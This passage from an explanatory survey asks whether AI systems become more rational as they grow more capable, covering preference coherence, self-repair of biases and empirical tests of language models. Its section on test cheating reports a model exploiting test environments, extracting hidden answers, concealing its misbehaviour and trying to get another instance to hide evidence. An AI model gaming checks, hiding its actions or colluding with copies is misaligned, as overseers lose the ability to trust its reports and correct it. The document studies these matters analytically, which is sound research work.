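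A trader may seem able to exploit her. She starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Then he offers her the egg without the dollar, and she may accept again, which would leave her with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She is no worse off by her own preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy never requires resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan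 that one would now rather abandon, and which Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against. If Thornley is right, this also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, because they assume completeness.

A critic in the comments replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent will pay some amount, positive or negative, to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever makes it pay more than it receives. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. An agent that can put a price on every move has no preferential gaps, so the theorem assumes completeness. The critic conceded this but thought the important question was why an AI system would have goals at all.

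Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who popularized the exploitation argument, asked Thornley for an example of behaviour that is "incoherent yet not dominated", meaning inconsistent without being wasteful. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* gives the example of a scientist who searches for alien life even though the search could end in an invasion as well as a Nobel Prize. This doesn't meet the challenge, because expected utility theory can account for a gamble whose outcomes differ greatly in value, and for someone who values searching for its own sake.

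The owner of the egg is a better example. She might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, but if she had started with the album, she might have traded it for the egg alone. No complete ranking allows both choices, because it would have to put the egg at least as high as the egg with a dollar. Yet she never loses a dollar in either case. Her policy requires her to remember what she has turned down, which could be a burden for an agent that makes millions of trades. Thornley's objection therefore defeats the claim that every advanced agent must maximize expected utility, but advanced agents still have good reason to avoid cycles. Some AI safety researchers even want to give AI systems preferential gaps.

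### The cost of being consistent

Avoiding circular preferences also takes resources, and may take more than the agent would lose by having them. To exploit these preferences, someone has to know about them, have the right goods to offer and want to take advantage. Suppose the chance of such an exploiter turning up is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the exploiter takes 3 units of resources before the agent notices. The expected loss is 0.0003 units a year, so an agent that used more than this to search for cycles would be wasting resources. The bounded-optimal program for a limited machine may therefore contain inconsistencies.

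Successful organizations tolerate cyclic preferences. Suppose three company directors rank three projects, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each director's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Companies in competitive markets still let their boards vote, even though voting can produce such cycles. Omohundro himself remarks that a system made of many components is often irrational as a whole because its individually rational parts conflict.

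Consistent preferences give an AI system only limited protection against losing money. A swindler can lie to it, and an investor who knows more about the market can profit by trading with it, even if its preferences are not circular. A developer might therefore protect it better by teaching it about fraud and finance.

An AI system is more exposed to exploitation than most people, however. It may deal with millions of customers, and anyone can probe it repeatedly or study a copy. Programs that look for profitable inconsistencies could make exploiters much more common. The pressure towards coherence should be strongest where informed adversaries can gain from a system's mistakes, and weak where nobody is looking for them. This suggests uneven progress. A system might, for example, become consistent about prices long before it becomes consistent about the evidence for its own reliability.

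### Repairs by a biased system

A system that rewrites itself has to use its current judgment to decide what to fix. A mistaken belief that 51 is prime disappears because it plays no part in designing the successor. A bias that affects the design process is harder to remove. Suppose a system is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, and it must choose between two possible successors. One also reports 95 percent on those questions, while the other reports 70 percent. If the system judges their answers against its own opinions, it will conclude that the first is accurate and that the second, which is actually better, is underconfident.

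The system could avoid this mistake by testing both successors on questions whose answers it can check, such as tomorrow's weather. Self-improvement should therefore correct biases that cause measurable errors more reliably than biases about matters where feedback is slow or missing. The second group includes biases about long-term plans and the system's own motives, where self-deception would be most dangerous.

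*Why will an AGI be rational?* concedes that a system could have a strong irrational aversion to changing its own irrationalities, and so keep them. The paper considers such stable but irrational systems artificial and much less numerous than rational ones, and concludes that most self-modifying systems will end up rational. But the number of possible systems of each kind doesn't show which kind is likely to result, because developers don't choose starting points at random. If training happened to reward a bias, it might also reward defending that bias.

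Some defects change form when a system tries to repair them. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Donald Hobson describes an agent that cares only about the next hour, whichever hour that is. If it builds a successor, that successor will care only about the hour after the successor is built. The new goal is consistent over time, but not one that anyone would consider sensible. Aeons later, the successor may have taken over the universe and still be devoting everything to time travel, in case it can improve that first hour.

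An agent may also be unable to reach the standard it would like to meet. A causal reasoner that betrays its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma has reason to build successors that reason differently. But according to an argument that Krueger reports, it can't become the ideal agent this way, because the ideal agent would have had to reason differently all along. This fits his suggestion that self-improvement may not cross certain limits. He adds that random changes combined with competition might take AI systems past limits they would never cross deliberately.

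### What follows for making AI rational first

If the thesis is true in its strong form, capability research will eventually produce rational systems whether or not anyone works on rationality. Work on rationality might still make this happen sooner, but developers would do better to concentrate on the systems' goals, since coherence doesn't determine them. Krueger points out that developers also couldn't keep a system safe reliably by making it short-sighted or limiting the hypotheses it considers, because it would tend to outgrow such limits. Scientist AI, which lacks goals, might likewise develop them. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't fully answer Vervaeke's worry about self-deception, because coherent beliefs can still be false. Its supporters would also have to show that capable systems converge on accurate beliefs.

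If the thesis is false, systems can become extremely capable and keep their biases, so the advice to work on their rationality has a clear purpose. Developers could then also leave some irrationality in place as a means of control. Krueger finds this prospect exciting but warns against relying on it. He imagines AI systems like superintelligent humans that have many cognitive biases and still thoroughly outcompete people.

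The thesis may also be true only in the limit, after a long period of self-improvement or an enormous amount of training. The objections are weaker against this version than against the strong one, because they show only that a system can keep a bias for years if removing it takes a lot of resources, if nobody exploits it, or if the bias itself leads the system to keep it. During those years, the system might already run companies or design its successors. A capable, self-deceived system would do its damage then, and becoming rational later wouldn't help the people it had harmed. Making AI rational first is therefore most useful if AI would become rational by itself, but late.

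Developers have to act before they know which version is true. Abram Demski, a researcher who took part in the discussion of *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, argues that even a 1 percent chance that the thesis is true has most of the same implications for strategy as knowing it is true. He would require strong arguments from anyone whose safety plan depends on its being false. Krueger basically agrees, but doesn't think researchers should pursue only plans they are highly confident in. He would rather they reduce the risk as fast as possible, including by making unsafe-looking methods safer. If a laboratory trained a system to be short-sighted, for example, Demski would want evidence that the short-sightedness would last, while Krueger could support the work without that evidence if it made an accident less likely.

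## Tests of rationality in language models

Researchers can partly measure whether AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. They have tested whether language models have consistent preferences, express confidence that matches their accuracy, show biases that psychologists have found in people, and do what their own reasoning recommends. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it matters which standard of rationality each test applies.

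### Rival standards

In *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared how four fields define rationality and found no definition that serves every purpose. The failures in the table are invented examples.

| Field | Main standard of rationality | A failure by that standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Acting for the best expected outcome | A delivery robot takes a road that it has good evidence is closed |
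| Economics | Having consistent preferences and maximizing utility | A buyer refuses a lamp at $10 and pays $12 for it a minute later, though nothing else has changed |
| Philosophy | Having good reasons for beliefs and actions | A man believes a rumour and can give no reason for believing it |
| Psychology | Contested: following logic and probability, or using shortcuts that work within human limits | A patient ignores how rare a disease is when she reads her test result, though some psychologists might defend the shortcut |

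Researchers can judge either a system's reasoning or its behaviour. Most tests assess behaviour because it is easier to observe, but a system may reach a good answer by bad reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also distinguish competence, meaning what a system knows and can do, from performance, which is what it shows on a particular test. A model that could solve a long sum by writing out the steps may fail if the tester demands a one-word reply, and that failure reflects the test's format more than the model's competence.

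A further difficulty with language models has been called the "GenAI Evaluation Paradox". Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text, but people judge its output as they would judge human speech. A model that convincingly continues a flat-earther's blog has done what it was trained to do, but readers will still find the result irrational. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because developers also train many models by rewarding them for solving problems. If such a model contradicts itself halfway through a problem, it fails by a standard close to the one used in its training.

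### Consistent preferences in larger models

The main evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Here, "prefer" describes a model's choices and implies nothing about feelings.

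The researchers asked each question in both orders, because a model might simply favour the first option. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and would count as indifferent. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*) for how much that utility fluctuates:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

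Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each, the distance is the difference in averages, 0.6, divided by the square root of the summed variances, also 0.6. That gives 1, so the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. The more accurately such utilities predict choices the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

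Prediction became more accurate and preference cycles became rarer as models grew larger. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 percent. Random choices would give 25 percent, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three comparisons are cycles. But transitivity is easy to satisfy, since a program that always preferred whichever description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle.

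Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested for the other properties of an expected utility maximizer. One test compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the lottery's expected utility, and the two were closer in larger models. This was also true when the models had to work out the probabilities, for example by treating a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election as a mixture of victories by particular candidates.

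Another test examined whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. In each of 20 small scenarios, two starting situations could each lead to either of two endings. For instance, the chance of the good ending might be 70 percent from one start and 20 percent from the other. An agent that values a start only for what it leads to should value the two starts in line with those chances. Larger models came closer to doing this, and the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones.

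These results support the expectation that coherence comes with capability, but two other findings from the same study complicate that picture. In open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to discounting delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. This pattern makes an agent plan to wait for a larger reward and later change its mind. In this respect larger models look less like ideal agents, although Mazeika and colleagues asked every question from the standpoint of the present and so did not observe any reversals.

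A model's forced choices can also conflict with what it says when asked directly. Researchers calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Its choices may fit one ranking very well even though that ranking contradicts its stated principle.

### Whether one ranking explains the choices

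Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers (which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life), and two did not (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit).

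The test is stricter than checking for cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and ordinary random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either neighbouring pair. Picking A over C only 60 percent of the time would break the rule without creating a cycle, since A still beats C. The seven models broke the rule more often than a single noisy ranking would allow, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. Some also produced cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

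Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. This could produce cycles, just as the three company directors' votes do. A model that answered as each director a third of the time would make each choice in the cycle in two-thirds of trials. A model might acquire several rankings by learning from millions of writers with incompatible values.

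To test the idea, the researchers estimated how many rankings each model effectively used.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, but it can't be the whole explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the estimate was 1.0, yet those models also broke the rule. Chawla and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as comparing items on several dimensions at once.

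OLMo 3 effectively used almost five different rankings of cities by population. More than one ranking of jokes could reflect varied tastes, but population is a matter of fact, so these rankings show a fault in the model's beliefs. A model can therefore fail an economist's test of preferences because it lacks epistemic rationality.

The newer study conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it appears to. Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, while *Utility Engineering* found that preference cycles fell below 1 percent only in the largest models it tested. A model could also have very few cycles and still break the stricter rule many times. The newer study does weaken the claim that a model has one set of values, because the average over many answers may not match any of the rankings behind them, and a user sees only one answer.

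Statistical models of choice often allow for lapses as well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fifteen economic choice tasks for estimating a language model's preferences together with its errors. It assumes that the language model chooses wrongly more often when two options are close in value, and that it sometimes answers at random. Separating errors from preferences is sensible, since people can press the wrong button without having changed their minds. But random lapses at a constant rate can't explain what Chawla and colleagues found, because such lapses pull every percentage towards 50 without changing which is larger, and so would not break the rule.

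Prices are a harder test than rankings because the amounts have to agree as well as the order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a traveller's or tenant's wishes to six models. They asked how much the person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room and, in other questions, how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

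Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a morning flight and $240 for an evening one, and both cost $200. The evening flight should then need a $60 discount to be equally attractive. If the model answers $25 when asked for the discount directly, no single set of values fits all three answers. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers removes random variation but not this $35 disagreement. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements that persisted after averaging, particularly between these two kinds of question.

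The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the study is better evidence of what they believe about other people's preferences than of their own. But an assistant that shops for people needs such beliefs, and a trader could exploit inconsistent ones. If the assistant valued a swap between two flights differently depending on how a website described it, the website could choose whichever description led the customer to pay more.

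### Known biases and the effect of thinking

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models complied more often in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The paper concludes that without thinking mode, models often fail basic requirements of rational choice.

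They then studied one small thinking model, Qwen3 4B, in more detail. A chooser who maximizes expected money should prefer a 10 percent chance of $100 to a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3 followed this rule closely. It treated a stated probability of 30 percent as 30 percent, whereas people tend to distort probabilities. It also showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

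Rationality does not require maximizing expected money. Expected utility theory allows someone to take the $5 if the first few dollars matter most to her, as long as her choices are consistent. The improvement on the axioms is therefore better evidence of rationality than the model's indifference to risk.

Other biases remained. The models asked less for a thing they owned than they would pay to acquire it, the reverse of a common human bias. Qwen3 also usually preferred a gamble with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. If nothing suggests that the unknown odds are better or worse than even, expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer the known gamble. The model had learned to calculate with probabilities but usually avoided gambles for which it had to supply the probability itself.

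The researchers also tried to influence the models' choices by prompting them to feel emotions. When told to feel fear, Qwen3 almost never gambled, however good the odds, and when told to feel anger, it accepted gambles that lost money on average. The fearful model could reason that the gamble was worth more and still decline because the user evidently wanted it to act afraid. Whether this is irrational depends on what the user wanted. Declining is a good choice if the model is supposed to play a coward, but a model giving investment advice would be dangerous if a stray sentence could make it act afraid.

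Tak and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistent but also more open to such influence. This complicates the analogy with people. A user who switches on thinking makes the decision that Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. The model then reasons better, but from whatever premises the prompt contains.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Averages over many answers can hide how much a model's answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail mostly by making the same mistake repeatedly or by making different mistakes each time. They split error into squared bias and variance, as in the example of the train delays, with variance now measuring how much a model's answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

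incoherence = variance ÷ error

Incoherence in this sense concerns repeated attempts at one task, not conflicts among preferences. Take two invented models that are equally inaccurate.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Erratic | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

The steady model has learned something wrong, so it repeats the same mistake. The erratic model is nearly right on average, but any single answer may be far off. Averaging eight independent answers divides the variance by eight, which reduces the erratic model's error from 0.20 to 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. The steady model's error falls only to 0.1825, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the answers share.

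Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family on tasks with clear targets, including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, incoherence increased as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the study also compared answers to the same question. When a model happened to reason for longer than its own median on that question, its errors were substantially more incoherent, though its accuracy hardly changed. Asking for more reasoning, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4. So length itself is probably not the cause. A model may reason for longer because it has lost track of the problem,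 while a larger reasoning budget may let it find and correct mistakes.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or increased on the hardest ones. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

Greater incoherence in this finding doesn't mean more erratic answers unless the variance itself has grown, because incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on hard questions, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. The large model is less biased and has half the variance, but its incoherence is 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for the small model, because bias fell faster than variance.

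Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks had apparently learned the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily. This is relevant to the argument that training on hard tasks produces planners, because a network that has learned a goal well may still pursue it unsteadily.

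In another part of the study, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. These rankings are weak evidence about the entities themselves. People may see a single purpose more easily in an ant than in a university because they know less about ants.

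*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* may both be right, though they appear to reach opposite conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and averaged many replies, which suits a model whose opinions are stable. Hägele and colleagues studied long chains of reasoning and action, where a small early difference can make two attempts diverge. A model could choose the same outcome every time someone asked and still pursue it differently on each run of a long project. Averaging helps when a model is answering questions, but an agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

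The tasks also had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe developers had trained the models towards roughly the right objective. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a system that has thoroughly learned a wrong goal.

### Confidence and guessing

Epistemic rationality also requires confidence to match the evidence. A model is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30 percent chance every morning, without showing which days are more likely to be rainy.

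*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently because training and evaluation reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets ten of them right.

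| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score, no penalty | Score, minus 1 for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The model that makes 30 false statements ranks higher without a penalty for wrong answers and lower with one. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3 points. Kalai and colleagues want to change how established tests are scored instead of adding new hallucination tests, because developers compete on the established ones.

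If they are right, a model can lack epistemic rationality because its developers successfully rewarded something else. Guessing helps it score well, even though guessing is a bad way to tell people what is true. More capability of the same kind would not correct this, although a model that knew more would need to guess less often. Changing the reward might correct it, and developers wouldn't have to give the model any concern for truth in Vervaeke's sense.

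Guessing does not explain every false statement. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions on which the models of the time often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When the researchers asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its own and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. The figures are now of historical interest, but the behavior comes close to self-deception in the weak sense that applies to machines, because the models defended their answers with claims they could often identify as false in a separate question.

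### Knowing and doing

A model may also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) called this the "knowing-doing gap" in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* and studied it in simple games, including noughts and crosses and multi-armed bandits. A bandit problem is like a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where a player has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one found so far.

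Suppose one machine pays out 40 percent of the time and another 60 percent. A player wins on her first try at the worse machine, loses on her first try at the better one, and never goes back to it. Over 1,000 further rounds, she will win about 400 times instead of 600. Schmied and colleagues call this fault greediness. They also found frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action has appeared most often, even if it has done badly.

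The knowing-doing gap, in which a model gives a correct explanation and then makes a bad move, is the closest machine equivalent to a smoker who wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes. It differs from greediness caused by ignorance because the knowledge is already in the model. However, the written explanation may not determine the model's next move, so the gap may only mean that two loosely connected processes produced the explanation and the move.

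Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap by using reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning. The trained models also explored more and made better decisions. As with Bayesian teaching, the training made the models both more rational and more capable at the same task.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a different gap, between what a model prefers and what it works for. They repeated the forced-choice procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so by this measure the models' preferences were highly coherent.

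The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of other language models chose the better entry without knowing which was which. If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the entries for those outcomes should have won more often.

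| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator) against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to quality. The effort instructions show that the models could have done better and that the panel could detect the improvement. The harmful outcomes, which were generally objectionable and not taken from each model's ranking, show that a stated consequence can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are no evidence that it will act on the same preferences elsewhere.

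Equal effort can be rational. A good translator works as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she admires, because she wants to do her job well. A model may similarly have learned to write as well as it is instructed to. But in that case its ranking of outcomes is not a list of its goals, and it would be a mistake to predict its conduct as if it were. The result also doesn't show that models pursue no goals, since the tasks let them choose only how well to write.

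### When a model cheats on the test

Some models pursue success on a test so persistently that the test no longer measures what it was meant to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests were checking, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

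METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, so its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
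| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical example shows how a modest number of attempts can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people a full day. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent (three out of five) if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time, so a full day is beyond the model's horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two. METR regards none of its own three figures as a robust measurement.

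Evaluators usually score cheating as failure, which implies that the model could not have solved the task honestly. That may be false, but scoring cheating as success would give the model credit for work it didn't do. The distinction between competence and performance applies here again, though finding the exploit also took considerable competence.

Whether the cheating was irrational depends on the model's goal. If the goal was to pass the hidden tests, finding out what they checked was an effective way to do so, and therefore instrumentally rational. As of 2019, Krueger had not seen ordinary learning programs try this kind of trick.

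If GPT-5.6 was trying to do what its testers asked, something went wrong. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading instructions too permissively. A model that misreads its instructions as allowing any method makes an epistemic error, then chooses sensibly given that error. If it instead recognises the limits but puts finishing first, its priorities differ from the user's, but it has made no error about the facts.

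Concealment helps to distinguish these cases, because someone who thinks a shortcut is allowed has no reason to hide it. METR observed that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat, and OpenAI told METR of incidents including attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence. This suggests that misunderstanding is not the whole explanation.

A model might also cheat out of habit, without pursuing any goal. If training had rewarded it for passing tests by any method, it might try exploits automatically. An evaluator could check for this by telling the model that every submission will be inspected and any exploit will score zero, or by making the exploit more laborious than an honest solution. The model should then give up exploits if it chose them for their effect on its score, but continue if it used them out of habit. METR thinks that prompts and the wording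 of tasks can influence how often models cheat, but a habit could also be sensitive to wording, so only a change in the incentives would show whether the cheating is habitual.

From the available evidence, the cheating looks more like a narrow kind of instrumental rationality than a lack of it. The model adapted its exploits to particular tasks, and some exploits took several steps that made sense only as a way to get past the tests. Similarly, a student who steals an exam paper is dishonest, but we wouldn't call this dysrationalia. If her theft is a failure of rationality at all, the fault is in her goals.

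The behaviour also occurred outside examinations. Transformer reports that when OpenAI reran real coding tasks from its employees with the new model, about one in 400 included an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The model took such actions far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A developer who planned to withhold money or internet access until a system had passed tests of its reasoning would therefore need to know whether it passed by reasoning well about the questions or about the examiner.

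## The orthogonality thesis and rationality about ends

A more rational system would be better at reaching its goals, but its goals might still be bad. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so no amount of intelligence guarantees good goals. The thesis treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of π forever.

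Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis sounds strange because people judge it by human minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved. An AI system need not care about any of these for its own sake.

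### How much follows from the definition

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and working out means to ends. Much of his thesis follows from this definition. Suppose a planning program predicts the results of three proposals for a paper clip factory.

| Proposal | Clips made (millions) | Forest left (hectares) | Score if a hectare is worth a million clips |
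|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest and build there | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Build on a disused site | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

The program will clear the forest if it scores proposals only by how many clips they produce, build nothing if it scores them only by how much forest they preserve, and choose the disused site if it uses the combined score. Its predictions are the same in all three cases, so a developer could change its goal without making it any better or worse at predicting. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also separates goals from ability, because the environment determines what earns reward.

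Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that this instrumental definition of intelligence is one of several. If intelligence included the ability to choose worthwhile ends, as wisdom arguably does, the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. Bostrom uses the instrumental definition because someone who wants to predict what a system will do needs to know how well it pursues its goals, whether or not a philosopher would call those goals rational.

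The definition doesn't settle whether a real machine could combine any goal with any level of skill. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

The definition also doesn't show which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes switching between the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and a stronger claim that makes one seem likely. Bostrom bases his own claim about likelihood on engineering instead. He expected a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating π, to be easier to build than one with human values. That is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing before anyone gives them a task.

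The orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, but Bostrom says it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might work so differently from a person that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. The first possibility assumes that the desire would survive the gain in intelligence. An addict who became far more intelligent might stop wanting his drug, and we can't settle whether he would by defining intelligence.

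### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he set such goals aside and defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

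Armstrong begins with ideal agents that nobody could build, such as Hutter's AIXI. AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, so in theory it could pursue any measurable goal. Turning to physically possible machines, Armstrong argues that a critic who says no efficient machine could have the goal of making paper clips must also claim that a society would fail to design one even if it spent a million years and enormous resources trying.

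Armstrong then considers machines about as capable as people. Human goals already vary enormously, and people will pursue almost any goal if someone threatens to kill them otherwise. He proposes building a similar threat into a single system. One part is intelligent, and its main goal is to survive. The other is a simple program that measures progress towards some target and deletes the first part if there isn't enough. The whole system would pursue the target with all the intelligence of the first part.

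For superhuman machines, he relies on an Oracle, a hypothetical superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. Like Scientist AI, an Oracle could become part of an agent if someone connected it to a system with a goal. If a human-level system had the goal of making paper clips and followed the Oracle's answers, the two together would be a superintelligent paper clip maker. Anyone who thinks such a paper clip maker is impossible must also think nobody could build the Oracle.

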